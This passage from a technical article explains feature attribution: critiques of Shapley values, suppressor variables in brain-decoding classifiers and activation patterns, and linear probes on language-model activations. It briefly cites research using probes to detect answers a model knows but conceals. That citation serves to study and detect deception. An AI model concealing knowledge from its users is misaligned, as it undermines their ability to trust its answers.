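x_2 has the larger attribution in size, although it cannot change the class. The negative sign offers some help, since it shows that x_2 made the score lower than average while x_1 made it higher. A reader who looked only for features that favoured the positive class would correctly choose x_1.

That shortcut fails in other cases under the same rule. If x_1 is 0.3 and x_2 is 0.5, the score is 0.81, and the attributions are 0.16 for x_1 and zero for x_2. Yet only x_2 can change the class, by falling below 0.095. Its attribution is zero only because its value equals the mean.

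Score attributions cannot identify the pivotal feature because they do not depend on the intercept. If the intercept in the original example were −0.7 instead of 0.05, the score would be −0.142 and the class would be negative. Lowering x_1 to zero would not change the class, but raising x_2 to 0.38 would. The class and the pivotal feature would both have switched, while the attributions would still be 0.358 and −0.4.

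Applying SHAP to the class itself, coded as 1 for positive and 0 for negative, brings the threshold back in. If both features vary evenly, 82.4% of cases are positive. Fixing x_1 at 0.0526 raises this to 100%, while fixing x_2 at 0.3 lowers it to 81.25%. If x_1 comes first in the order, it adds 0.176 and x_2 adds nothing. If x_2 comes first, it subtracts 0.012 and x_1 then adds 0.188. The averages are in the last column:

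| Feature | Pivotal | Attribution of the score | Attribution of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 | yes | 0.358 | 0.182 |
| x_2 | no | −0.400 | −0.006 |

When we attribute the class, x_1 receives a far larger attribution than x_2. But the attribution to x_2 is not zero, because a value of 0.3 makes a positive result slightly less likely among cases in general. Critics of Shapley values consider even this small attribution a mistake.

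### The objection from logic

The criticism began with *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), and Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) restated it more briefly in *Explainability is NOT a Game*. They call a feature relevant to a case if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. They argue that an irrelevant feature should never appear more important than a relevant one.

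Their counterexample has four yes-or-no features. The class is 1 when feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. In the case they examine, all four features are 0, so the class is 0. Changing feature 2, 3 or 4 alone changes the class, and these three form the only minimal sufficient reason. Feature 1 is irrelevant because the class is 0 whenever the other three are 0. But its Shapley value of 0.172 is larger in magnitude than the −0.120 of each other feature.

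Feature 1 gets this number because it affects the class in other cases. The class is 1 in three of the eight cases where feature 1 is 0, and in none of the cases where it is 1. The Shapley value averages over all these cases, including those that differ from the present one in several features.

The two researchers then checked every possible non-constant classifier with four yes-or-no features. There are 65,534 of them, with 16 cases each.

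| What happens to an irrelevant feature | Classifiers with at least one such case | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Its Shapley value is not zero | 99.7% | 75% |
| It outranks a relevant feature | 61.7% | 10% |
| It outranks a relevant feature with the same sign | 11.6% | 1.1% |
| It ranks first | 1.9% | 0.16% |

The paper emphasises the percentages of classifiers, which make the problem look more common than the percentages of cases do. The sample also differs greatly from the classifiers people use. Fewer than 3% of these 65,534 classifiers are linear, and the counterexample is not linear.

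Linear classifiers can still have the problem. In the council [4; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1], suppose the member with 3 votes says no and the other four say yes. The proposal passes with 4 votes. Each of the four is pivotal, but the large member is irrelevant because the proposal would also pass if that member said yes. With even odds for every vote, the Shapley values for the result are −0.30 for the large member and 0.20 for each of the others, so the irrelevant member ranks first by magnitude.

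*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) gives general proofs that an irrelevant feature can have the largest attribution. A relevant feature can also get zero. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) use a model with two yes-or-no features that outputs 1 whenever x_1 is 1. When x_1 is 0, it outputs 1.5 if x_2 is 1 and −0.5 if x_2 is 0. When both features are 1, fixing x_1 guarantees the output. But x_1 contributes 0.25 when added first and −0.25 when added second, so its attribution averages to zero, while x_2 gets 0.25.

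*The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the fault to SHAP's value function, not to the Shapley value itself. The critics propose a different function, which gives a set of features 1 if it is a sufficient reason and 0 otherwise. Every irrelevant feature then gets zero. In the two-feature example, x_1 gets 1 and x_2 gets 0. In the council above, each of the four small members gets 1/4.

### How strong is the objection?

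One reply is that the sign resolves the difficulty. The large member's −0.30 correctly shows that its vote made the proposal less likely to pass, and few readers would conclude that the member caused the result. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this reply because in their example feature 1 neither helps produce the class nor could help change it. They also found reversals between features with the same sign.

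Such reversals cannot happen in a council whose members vote independently at even odds. An irrelevant member on the winning side always has fewer votes than a relevant one, since otherwise it could replace that member in a minimal sufficient reason. At even odds, a member on the winning side never has a larger Shapley value than another with more votes. So the sign resolves the ranking problem in councils if readers compare only the members who voted with the result.

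Another dispute concerns the definition of relevance. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) defends it as the one logicians have used since the 1990s to study abduction, or reasoning from a result to its explanation. That history makes the definition respectable, but it does not show that everyone who asks for an attribution wants to know about relevance. Létoffé and colleagues define an attribution as misleading when it fails to match relevance, so accepting their definition means accepting most of their conclusion.

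Relevance has weaknesses too. It treats x_2 in the two-feature example as completely unimportant, although x_2 would be pivotal if its range extended only 0.004 further down. It also gives the rarest value as much weight as the most common one. A person who wants a guarantee needs relevance, but an average may be more useful to someone who wants to know what usually happens.

The critics have a stronger case about the promises made for Shapley values. Marques-Silva and Huang quote Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, who wrote in an earlier paper that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of zero. The underlying condition covers only features that never change the average output, whichever set of other features they are added to. Many readers would take the promise to be much broader and to cover any feature that cannot change the present result.

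Defenders of SHAP also appeal to experience. Létoffé and colleagues quote recent work that cites the tool's "demonstrated effectiveness" and the more than 34,000 citations its founding paper had received by May 2025. They answer that popularity is no substitute for rigour, and call for a reassessment of the main conclusions researchers have drawn with SHAP. The citations are weak evidence, because a tool can help researchers find useful patterns and still explain one person's result poorly.

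Létoffé and colleagues used SHAP and their own tool, nuSHAP, to rank the features of a logistic regression on the Adult data for 50 randomly chosen people. They measured how well the two rankings agreed on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top few features. Agreement averaged 0.31 or 0.37, depending on whether the SHAP ranking took account of signs, and varied from person to person between 0.05 and 0.96.

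They conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the tools. That is fair for some of their data sets, such as images of handwritten digits, where agreement was close to zero, but too strong for a decision tree on the small iris data set, where agreement averaged 0.84. The comparison also cannot show which tool is right. nuSHAP checked whether a set was sufficient only against a sample of cases, so some of its guarantees might not hold for values missing from the sample. For a logistic regression, the budget method described above would have given an exact check.

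Exact answers sometimes take too long to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which applies Shapley values to database queries, accepts that SHAP fails a natural condition about irrelevant items. It also says that deciding whether a feature is relevant is computationally hard even for very simple kinds of classifier, so no measure that respects relevance can be fast in general. In a linear classifier, a feature is relevant if adding its reach to the combined reach of some group of other features takes the total from within the margin to beyond it. Checking this is the same calculation as checking whether a council member is a dummy. It is easy for a dozen features but can become very slow for hundreds.

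### What a zero attribution means

The logical objection applies even when the features are independent. Dependence between features creates further disagreement, because the value function can redraw the remaining features regardless of the fixed ones, or only from people who share the fixed values.

Take a moving company like the one in Datta and colleagues' example, and suppose it approves everyone who can lift heavy weights and nobody else. Half the applicants are women, and 80% of the men and 20% of the women can lift the weights. For a woman who can, the two methods divide the approval as follows:

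| Feature | Redrawn regardless of the fixed values | Redrawn from people who share them |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting ability | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Gender | 0 | −0.15 |

Gender has a coefficient of zero in this rule. The −0.15 appears because learning that an applicant is a woman lowers the chance of approval from 50% to 20%. This value correctly reflects what gender predicts, but an auditor could mistake it for evidence that the company uses gender. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* notes that only the first method guarantees zero for a feature that never changes the prediction, and that some implementations, including SHAP, use that method by default.

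*Null importance* (2026) argues more generally that the meaning of a zero depends entirely on the value function. It also considers a third method, which values a set of features by how well a model can predict with them. This kind of value function measures something about the world, and it can give credit to a feature that a good classifier would not need.

*MinShap* (2026) gives an example in which x_1 affects x_2, x_2 affects x_3, and x_3 affects the outcome, with random noise added at each step. Once x_3 is known, x_1 and x_2 add no information about the outcome, so a linear model fitted to enough data would give both of them coefficients near zero. Together, the three features explain 3 units of the outcome's variance. The Shapley value of x_1 is 1/3 of a unit, because the features can be added in six orders, and x_1 adds 1 unit in the two where it comes first and nothing in the others.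 The Shapley value of x_2 is 5/6, because x_2 adds information whenever it comes before x_3.

For this reason *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* advises against using such values to select features for scientific discovery. It also cites the statisticians Isabella Verdinelli and Larry Wasserman, who argue that the size of a Shapley value is hard to interpret because it combines so many different comparisons. A 2026 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, describes Shapley values as the only additive attributions that meet the standard conditions, given a suitable value function. Among their important limitations, it lists that they are sensitive to correlated features and give misleading results for some models.

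## Brain decoding: large coefficients on features that carry no signal

A good classifier can leave out a feature that predicts the class and depend heavily on one that is unrelated to it. Neuroscientists ran into the second problem when they began to treat classifier coefficients as maps of the brain.

### Reading a classifier as a map

In brain decoding, a researcher trains a classifier to work out what a person was seeing or doing from recordings of brain activity. The recordings may come from functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes called voxels, or from EEG, which measures voltage at electrodes on the scalp. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) describes a simple case in which a linear classifier decides whether someone was looking at a picture of a cat or a dog. If the classifier beats chance on new measurements,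 the recorded region must contain information about the picture.

To find where in the region that information was, researchers coloured each voxel of a brain image by its coefficient and took the brightest spots as the location. Gotsopoulos et al. (2018) describe this as a typical approach for linear classifiers, along with mapping each coefficient times its input.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warn that a surgeon who relied on such a map could cut into the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue. The coefficients matter much less in a brain–computer interface, which lets a paralysed person communicate through brain signals, because what its users need is accurate decoding.

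### A channel that records only noise

Suppose two electrodes record

x_1 = s + n
x_2 = n / 2

The signal s is 1 when a person imagines moving the right hand and −1 for the left hand. The noise n comes from something unrelated, such as the heartbeat, and is −2, 0 or 2 equally often. The following rule recovers the signal exactly:

score = x_1 − 2x_2 = s + n − n = s

The classifier is right every time, and its largest coefficient in magnitude belongs to the electrode that records no signal.

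To see how x_2 helps, take a trial in which x_1 is 1. Either the signal is 1 and there is no noise, or the signal is −1 and the noise is 2. x_2 distinguishes these cases because it is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The best possible classifier is right two thirds of the time using x_1 alone, and does no better than chance using x_2 alone. A feature like x_2, which is unrelated to the class but helps by cancelling noise in another feature, is called a suppressor.

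The suppressor's coefficient grows in magnitude as the suppressor records the noise more faintly. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) shows that if the first feature contains a_1 times the signal plus d_1 times the noise, and the second contains d_2 times the noise, the coefficients are 1/a_1 and −d_1/(a_1 d_2). An electrode that picked up a tenth of the noise instead of half would get a coefficient of −10. Multiplying each coefficient by its feature's standard deviation removes this effect, but x_2 still scores 1.63 in magnitude, compared with 1.91 for x_1.

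Noise seldom cancels perfectly. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyses two features whose noise has standard deviations s_1 and s_2 and a correlation of c. Only the first contains the signal, the second is a suppressor, and the best coefficients are in the ratio 1 to −c s_1/s_2. With the noise variances used in the paper's plots, 0.8 and 0.5, the suppressor's coefficient is about as large in magnitude as the informative feature's when the correlation is 0.8, and about an eighth as large when it is 0.1. The problem is therefore serious only where features share a lot of noise, which Kriegeskorte and Douglas note is true of neighbouring fMRI voxels.

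A suppressor can have a positive coefficient. In an example from Haufe and colleagues, the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated, so the classifier cancels it by adding the channels. The best coefficients are both positive, and the one on the channel without signal is twice as large as the other. Including the channel without signal raises the correlation with the class from 0.83 to 0.92.

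Activity at a particular time can also be a suppressor. A classifier that detects the response to a flash may subtract the activity just before the flash from the activity after it. A reader could mistake the large coefficient on the earlier interval for evidence that the brain responded before the flash.

A voxel with a coefficient of zero can still carry signal. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that a lasso penalty can drop one of two equally informative voxels, as it dropped age or experience from the wage model.

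### Turning coefficients into a pattern

Haufe and colleagues' remedy starts from the direction of the model. A decoder goes backwards, from the measurements to the signal. A forward model describes how the signal appears in each measurement:

x_i = a_i × score + e_i

Here a_i is how strongly the score appears in feature i, and e_i is the rest of that feature, which must be uncorrelated with the score. Both the features and the score are measured as differences from their averages. The numbers a_1, a_2 and so on form the activation pattern.

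To find a_i, take the covariance of both sides with the score. Covariance measures how two quantities vary together, and a quantity's covariance with itself is its variance. Because e_i is uncorrelated with the score, it drops out:

Cov(x_i, score) = a_i × Var(score)

The score is the sum of the products w_j x_j, so its covariance with x_i is the sum of Cov(x_i, x_j) × w_j over all features j. If C is the covariance matrix, the table of covariances between every pair of features, then

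a = C w / Var(score)

In the two-electrode example the signal has a variance of 1. Call the variance of the noise v. Then x_1 has variance 1 + v, x_2 has variance v/4, and their covariance is v/2. The score equals the signal, so its variance is 1, and

a_1 = (1 + v) × 1 + (v/2) × (−2) = 1
a_2 = (v/2) × 1 + (v/4) × (−2) = 0

The pattern correctly places the signal in the first electrode only, however strong the noise is.

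If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances, the pattern is proportional to the coefficients, so a map of the coefficients is safe to interpret. Haufe and colleagues say that channels in real brain data are rarely uncorrelated.

The formula simplifies further for classifiers fit by ordinary least squares, which calculates the coefficients by multiplying the inverse of C by the covariances between each feature and the class. Multiplying by C undoes the inverse, so the pattern is proportional to those covariances and, with two classes, to the difference between the class averages of each feature. An analyst could calculate this difference without training a classifier, so the corrected map describes the data more than the classifier. The equivalence is not exact for classifiers trained with a penalty or by logistic regression.

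### Simulated and recorded brains

Haufe and colleagues tested the correction on 100 simulated data sets, each with 1,000 measurements from 64 channels in a square grid. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a much stronger distractor appeared in the upper left and upper right. They trained logistic regressions to predict the class and compared several maps with the true location of the signal.

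| Map | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Coefficients, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Coefficients, lasso penalty | 0.65 |
| Coefficients, ridge penalty | 0.76 |
| Corrected patterns, all three classifiers | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Covariance of each channel with the class | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Correlation of each channel with the class | 0.87 |

Penalties brought the coefficients closer to the truth, but every classifier still had large coefficients in the upper right corner, where there was no signal. These coefficients were so stable across data sets that they would have passed a significance test. The simple correlation did worse than the covariance because the distractor's large variation in the upper left corner hid the signal there.

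The simulated data came from a linear forward model, so the simulation shows that the correction works when its assumptions hold. Recordings from real brains are a harder test, but the true answer is unknown. EEG allows a partial check, because the voltage from one small source spreads through the head in a predictable way. Haufe and colleagues took a five-minute recording from a person resting with closed eyes and extracted five components of the alpha rhythm, a regular oscillation of 8 to 13 cycles per second. There were no classes to predict, but each component was a weighted sum of the signals from 59 electrodes, so an electrode could still have a large coefficient without carrying the signal of interest.

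A single source in the brain explained each of the five patterns almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, but the correlations for the coefficients were only 0.27 to 0.56. The coefficients were largest over the middle of the head, even for three components whose patterns pointed to sources at the back, where visual areas are known to produce alpha rhythms.

Their fMRI example, from the visual cortex of a macaque, is less decisive. Coefficients and patterns were both high around the recording electrode. The patterns were smoother and followed the layers of the cortex more closely, as other studies of blood flow would suggest. But this comparison relies on what the researchers expected to see.

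### Where the pattern fails

The correction can only locate signal that the classifier has extracted. Suppose the classifier in the two-electrode example has coefficients 1 and −1, so it removes only half the noise. Its score is then s + n/2 and its pattern is 1.4 and 0.4, so the second electrode appears to contain signal, although the classifier is still right 83% of the time. Haufe and colleagues recommend checking a classifier's accuracy before interpreting its pattern. If the class is known, using the covariance with the class instead of the score avoids this error and gives 1 and 0 again.

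The largest entry in a pattern need not belong to the most informative feature, because an entry measures how strongly the signal appears in a feature, regardless of how noisy that feature is. A third electrode that recorded 10s plus its own independent noise with a standard deviation of 100 would have a pattern entry of 10, ten times that of x_1. But its correlation with the class would be only 0.1, compared with 0.52 for x_1.

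Correlations measure reliability, but the simulation showed that they can miss a strong signal when a distractor masks it. Haufe and colleagues still prefer correlations to covariances when a recording contains large artefacts that are slightly related to the task by chance, because these can dominate the covariances.

Patterns are also harder to interpret when brain processes occur together. If people tense their jaw whenever they imagine moving the right hand, the pattern will include the jaw muscles. The pattern correctly describes this association, but no analysis of the same data can determine whether the link comes from the brain or from a poorly designed experiment.

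The method also assumes linear relations. If a channel's activity varies more in one class than the other but has the same average in both, its covariance with the class is zero. For EEG, Haufe and colleagues note that linear patterns cannot recover the true sources once an analyst has transformed the recordings non-linearly. Estimating the covariance matrix also requires a lot of data when there are many channels.

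Even with a perfect pattern, a surgeon would not know where to cut. Kriegeskorte and Douglas stress that information can be present in a region without the rest of the brain using it, and that researchers ideally need to alter the activity and observe the consequences.

Kriegeskorte and Douglas prefer to interpret a decoder's accuracy rather than its coefficients. In the searchlight method, researchers train a separate classifier on a small sphere around each voxel and map each classifier's accuracy. In the example, a classifier trained on a sphere containing only the suppressor would perform at chance. With only the informative feature, accuracy would be 67%, and adding the suppressor would raise it to 100%, so suppressors can still affect where the map peaks. Above-chance accuracy shows that a sphere contains information but doesn't identify which voxel holds it.

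### Is the suppressor important?

The classifier uses x_2 even though its pattern entry is zero. If we keep x_1 and replace x_2 with its value from a random trial in which the noise was n′, the score becomes s + n − n′. When the signal is 1, the score falls below zero if n′ is larger than n, which happens in 3 of the 9 equally likely pairs of noise values. When the signal is −1, the score reaches zero or more if n′ is smaller than n, which also happens in 3 of the 9 pairs. The influence of x_2 is therefore 1/3.

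| Measure | x_1 | x_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 1 | −2 |
| Coefficient × standard deviation | 1.91 | −1.63 |
| Influence | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Best accuracy without this feature | 50% | 67% |
| Best accuracy with this feature alone | 67% | 50% |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 |

Researchers disagree about which of these rows an explanation should report. Some say it should describe what the model uses. If the second electrode comes loose and reads zero, a third of the decisions will be wrong, and an engineer needs to know that. Deleting x_2 because its pattern entry is zero would cause the same errors.

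The other side wants explanations to highlight only features related to the class. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally varies with age, so a good classifier may use age to correct for that. A doctor who sees age highlighted might conclude that age raises the risk, or might reject a sound model because the explanation seems wrong. Advice on how to obtain a better result can mislead in a similar way, since changing a suppressor can change the model's output without changing the patient's health.

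They also question whether the model in such examples uses the suppressor at all. If the heart beat differently, the readings from both electrodes would change together and the score would still equal s. Only a mismatch between the electrodes affects the score. This is a good reason not to treat the heartbeat as a cause of the decisions, but it doesn't help the engineer whose loose electrode creates such a mismatch.

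Haufe and colleagues point out that a hiring model may give a coefficient to sex, a protected attribute, to remove sex-related differences from another feature. An auditor should know this before asking the company to delete the attribute. Still, two applicants who differ only in their recorded sex could get different decisions, and some auditors will care about that whatever the reason for the coefficient.

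Researchers who use Shapley values call the two positions "true to the model" and "true to the data", which correspond to the two ways of redrawing features in the moving-company example. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* calls the choice between them controversial, and *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that it depends on the purpose. Redrawing features regardless of the fixed values, which is true to the model, was better at finding changes that would alter a model's prediction. In an experiment on gene activity, the method that is true to the data found more of the relevant features when the model had a lasso penalty, but the method that is true to the model did better when the model itself spread credit among correlated features.

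Being true to the data in this sense does not stop suppressors from getting credit. Suppose a trial has a signal of 1 and no noise, so x_1 is 1 and x_2 is 0. The average score is 0. Fixing only x_1 leaves it at 0, because x_1 = 1 is equally common with either signal, and fixing only x_2 also leaves it at 0. Fixing both raises it to 1. Each feature therefore gets a Shapley value of 1/2, even though the second electrode carries no signal.

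Much of the disagreement is about how to caption the maps. A map that highlights x_2 is correct if captioned "channels the classifier uses" but wrong if captioned "channels that contain the signal". Haufe and colleagues accept that no single explanation can serve every purpose, but argue that developers of explanation methods rarely state which conclusions can be drawn from their numbers.

### Testing explanation methods on suppressors

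Wilming and colleagues calculated how much importance several popular methods assign to a suppressor. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values and measures how much the error grows. In the two-electrode example, the mean squared error rises by 7.3 for x_1 and by 5.3 for x_2. The suppressor also gets credit from methods that set a feature's coefficient to zero or plot the average output against the feature, but the activation pattern gives it zero. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists eleven methods that can credit suppressors, including both versions of SHAP.

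Other researchers have used artificial images in which they know which pixels matter. In one task on the testing platform *EXACT* (2024), a classifier distinguishes a T-shaped figure from an L-shaped one. Smoothing the background makes pixels outside the figure share noise with pixels inside it, which turns the outside pixels into suppressors. Explanation methods tended to highlight these suppressors, and the methods' scores fell. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) applied sixteen methods to three types of neural network, with white noise, correlated noise or photographs as backgrounds. It reports that methods had also assigned a significant amount of importance to suppressors in earlier tests on linear data.

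These benchmarks count any importance assigned to a suppressor as an error. They show convincingly that the methods do not locate class information, but they cannot show that the methods misdescribe the model, since a perfect list of the pixels a model uses would also fail. Haufe co-wrote several of the papers that support this scoring rule, including Wilming and colleagues' analysis, so their agreement is not independent evidence for it.

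A model trained on watermarked photographs may have learned to use the watermark as a shortcut because it predicts the class in the training data, or it may only be cancelling the watermark's effect on other pixels. The difference matters for safety checks because a model that relies on the shortcut can fail badly on photographs without the watermark, while one that only cancels the watermark need not do any worse on them. Similarly, the two-electrode classifier would still be perfect if the noise disappeared. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that attribution methods alone cannot tell these cases apart.

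Haufe and colleagues also cite a controlled study in which explanation methods mostly highlighted visually prominent features, whether those features were informative, a nuisance or absent from training. If the highlighting hardly depends on what a model has learned, it reveals little about the model or the data.

### What counts as a correct explanation?

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (revised April 2026) proposes that developers first ask what users need to know, then define the problem mathematically, and then design a method. It offers the statistical association property as one formal test. A method passes only if every feature it calls important is, taken alone, statistically related to the class. The activation pattern passes this test in the two-electrode example. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends the idea of the pattern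 to non-linear models.

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* instead counts a feature as important only if removing it makes the model's predictions worse. x_2 is therefore important, because the best accuracy falls from 100% to 67% without it. Two identical voxels would both be unimportant, since either can replace the other, although both may be closely related to the class. Haufe and colleagues object that tests based on removing features will always make a method that credits suppressors look accurate. Supporters of the removal rule can answer that predictions really do get worse without the suppressor.

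Martin and Haufe (2026) acknowledge in *cc-Shapley* that the association property has a weakness, because some features are informative only in combination. Their example is the product of two independent coin flips coded as 0 and 1. With that coding, each flip is informative alone, because a 0 guarantees a product of 0. The example works if the flips are coded as −1 and 1. Neither flip then predicts the product alone, but together they determine it, so a rule that treats both as unimportant can't explain the perfect prediction.

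Their alternative uses knowledge of causes. Suppose a doctor tests for diabetes by measuring blood glucose, but the patient has eaten breakfast. Glucose is

G = 85 + 0.4 × C + 40 × Y + random noise

where C is the carbohydrate eaten and Y is 1 for the 15% of patients who have diabetes. With the noise that they assume, which has a standard deviation of 10, the best classifier is linear:

score = 0.4 × G − 0.16 × C − 43.7

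The coefficient for breakfast is negative because a large breakfast explains a high glucose reading without diabetes. Under ordinary Shapley values, a large breakfast therefore appears to go with a lower risk, which a reader could mistake for a health benefit.

To calculate the value of breakfast, Martin and Haufe replace "given that we observe this glucose level" with "if we set glucose to this level". Artificially setting the level breaks its link with both breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast no longer provides any information about the disease and its value is zero. The calculation requires a diagram of what causes what, which researchers generally cannot work out from data alone. In many brain-recording studies, researchers are trying to discover that diagram.

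A value of zero is right for a patient who wonders whether breakfast protects against diabetes, but it would mislead a doctor deciding whether to ask about breakfast. At a glucose reading of 135, the chance of diabetes is 66% for a patient whose C is 60 and 0.3% for one whose C is 100. Without asking, the doctor would have to give both patients the same estimate, 37%.

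## Linear probes in language models: the largest inputs and the useful ones

Researchers who study language models can record every internal value exactly, and they can change any value and run the model again to see whether that value matters. Neuroscientists can rarely alter activity in a human brain to run the same kind of test.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, which is a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand long. Each position in the list is a dimension. A linear probe is a linear classifier that uses the activations in a hidden state as features to detect a property of the text, such as whether a statement is true. To build one, a researcher runs the model on labelled statements, records the hidden state at a chosen token, often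 the last, and fits a coefficient for each dimension.

The probe does not change the language model. The model's later layers process the activations independently of the probe, so a dimension can be essential to the model but useless to the probe, or the reverse.

### A few enormous activations

In the final layer of XLNet, a language model from 2019, one of the 768 dimensions averages 180, while the others average about −0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.77. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that in the two layers before the final one, a single dimension supplied more than 99% of the average cosine similarity, a common measure of how alike two hidden states are. Yet setting the dominant dimensions to zero in the final layer of XLNet or GPT-2 hardly changed the words the model predicted.

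Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found even larger values in newer models. These are the sizes, ignoring sign, in one hidden layer of each:

| Model | Largest | Second largest | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2,622 | 1,547 | 0.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,264 | 781 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7,100 | 5,296 | 0.3 |

The huge values always occur in the same two dimensions of a given model, and only at a few tokens, such as the first token of the text. They vary little relative to their size. The largest in Llama 2 7B averages 2,557 across texts, with a standard deviation of 141.

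To test whether the models relied on these values, Sun and colleagues changed them at the layer where they first appear. They measured accuracy on five question-answering tests and perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Change | 7B perplexity | 7B accuracy | 13B perplexity | 13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
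| Set to their averages | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting just four activations to zero ruined the 7B model's predictions, but setting four median-sized activations to zero did no harm.

The account in the loan rule works the same way. If the lender's software recorded everyone's account as zero, every score would fall by 2 and the lender would refuse all applicants, but recording the average, which is 1, would change nothing. The language model depends on the huge activations being present, but it makes almost no use of how they differ between texts.

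The XLNet result is consistent with this because Timkey and van Schijndel removed dimensions at the end of the network, where little computation remains, while Sun and colleagues intervened near the beginning. Early removal probably does damage by disrupting attention, the step in which each token collects information from other tokens. In Llama 2, most attention goes to the tokens with the huge activations. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), the model's normalization step turns these tokens into nearly constant inputs, which lets them absorb attention. Models that Sun and colleagues trained with constant terms built into attention did not develop huge activations.

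*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still describes massive activations as pervasive, but their size varies between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured a maximum activation near 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and only 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B.

### What a huge input does to a probe

If a probe gives a coefficient of 0.01 to a dimension that is always 2,557, the dimension adds the same 25.57 to every score, like the account in the loan rule. Removing the dimension and adding 25.57 to the intercept would change no decisions, even though the dimension has by far the largest input and possibly the largest contribution.

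Real activations are not perfectly constant. The huge activation's standard deviation of 141 is only 6% of its size, 2,557, but it is about 470 times that of a median-sized activation in the same model, 0.3. If both had the same coefficient, the huge activation would move the score about 470 times as much. A probe fitted to predict labels can avoid this by giving the huge activation's dimension a tiny coefficient.

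A simpler probe, the mean-difference probe, has no such protection. Each coefficient is the dimension's average in one class minus its average in the other. With 100 texts in each class, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 20 in the largest dimension and 0.04 in the median-sized one. Because the largest dimension has a standard deviation of 141, a coefficient of 20 would move scores by about 2,800, enough to outweigh all the other dimensions.

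Standardising the activations solves this problem. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses a mean-difference method to identify answers that a model knows but conceals. On Gemma 3, a Google model with very large activations, the method's recognition score rose from 0.389 to 0.735 after standardisation. Standardising can change which probe a particular method finds, although, as *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) points out, it cannot change whether any linear probe could separate the classes.

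The choice of token also matters. In Llama 2 13B, only the first token has huge activations, so a probe that takes its inputs from the end of a sentence isn't exposed to them. In the 7B model, they also occur at the first full stop or line break. If a probe on the 7B model used the last token of each text, the dimension would be enormous for texts with one sentence and ordinary for texts with several. It would then be a good indicator of length, and if the true texts happened to be shorter, the probe could easily end up classifying by length instead of truth.

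### Two directions for the same property

A probe's coefficients define a direction in activation space. Logistic regression finds the direction that best separates the labelled examples, while the mean difference runs from the centre of one class to the centre of the other.

In the two-electrode example, the best classifier has coefficients of 1 for the first channel and −2 for the second, because the second channel cancels noise. But the class means differ by 2 in the first channel and 0 in the second. This difference in means matches the activation pattern that Haufe and colleagues recommend for locating a signal.

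Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, make the same argument about language models. If a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated property along another, and the two are not at right angles, logistic regression finds a direction tilted away from the truth direction. The tilt reduces interference from the unrelated property, so the probe classifies statements like those in its training data better, but its direction is a less accurate estimate of the truth direction.

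Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, study a whole range of directions between these extremes:

w = (C + λI)⁻¹ × mean difference

Here C is the within-class covariance matrix, I is the identity matrix, and a larger λ makes the covariances affect the coefficients less. In the two-electrode example, a λ near zero gives coefficients in the ratio 1 to −2. Setting λ to the average variance of the two channels gives 1 to −0.57, and a very large λ gives 1 to 0, the same ratio as in the difference between the class means.

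The angle between the two directions varies a lot in practice. Their cosine is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared logistic regression with the mean difference and found cosines of 0.98 to 0.99 for compassion. For honesty, the cosines were 0.94 in a Llama model and 0.80 in a Qwen model, where the honest and dishonest examples overlapped more. Sadeghi and Becker's most probe-like directions had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference.

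Individual coefficients are even less informative when there are more dimensions than examples. Sadeghi and Becker estimated their truth directions from 2,944 labelled answers, fewer than the dimensions in each hidden state. Many different sets of coefficients then give the same training scores, as with age and experience in the wage model. An analyst could make almost any coefficient the largest without changing any decision on the training data, although decisions on new texts might change.

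### Changing the activations

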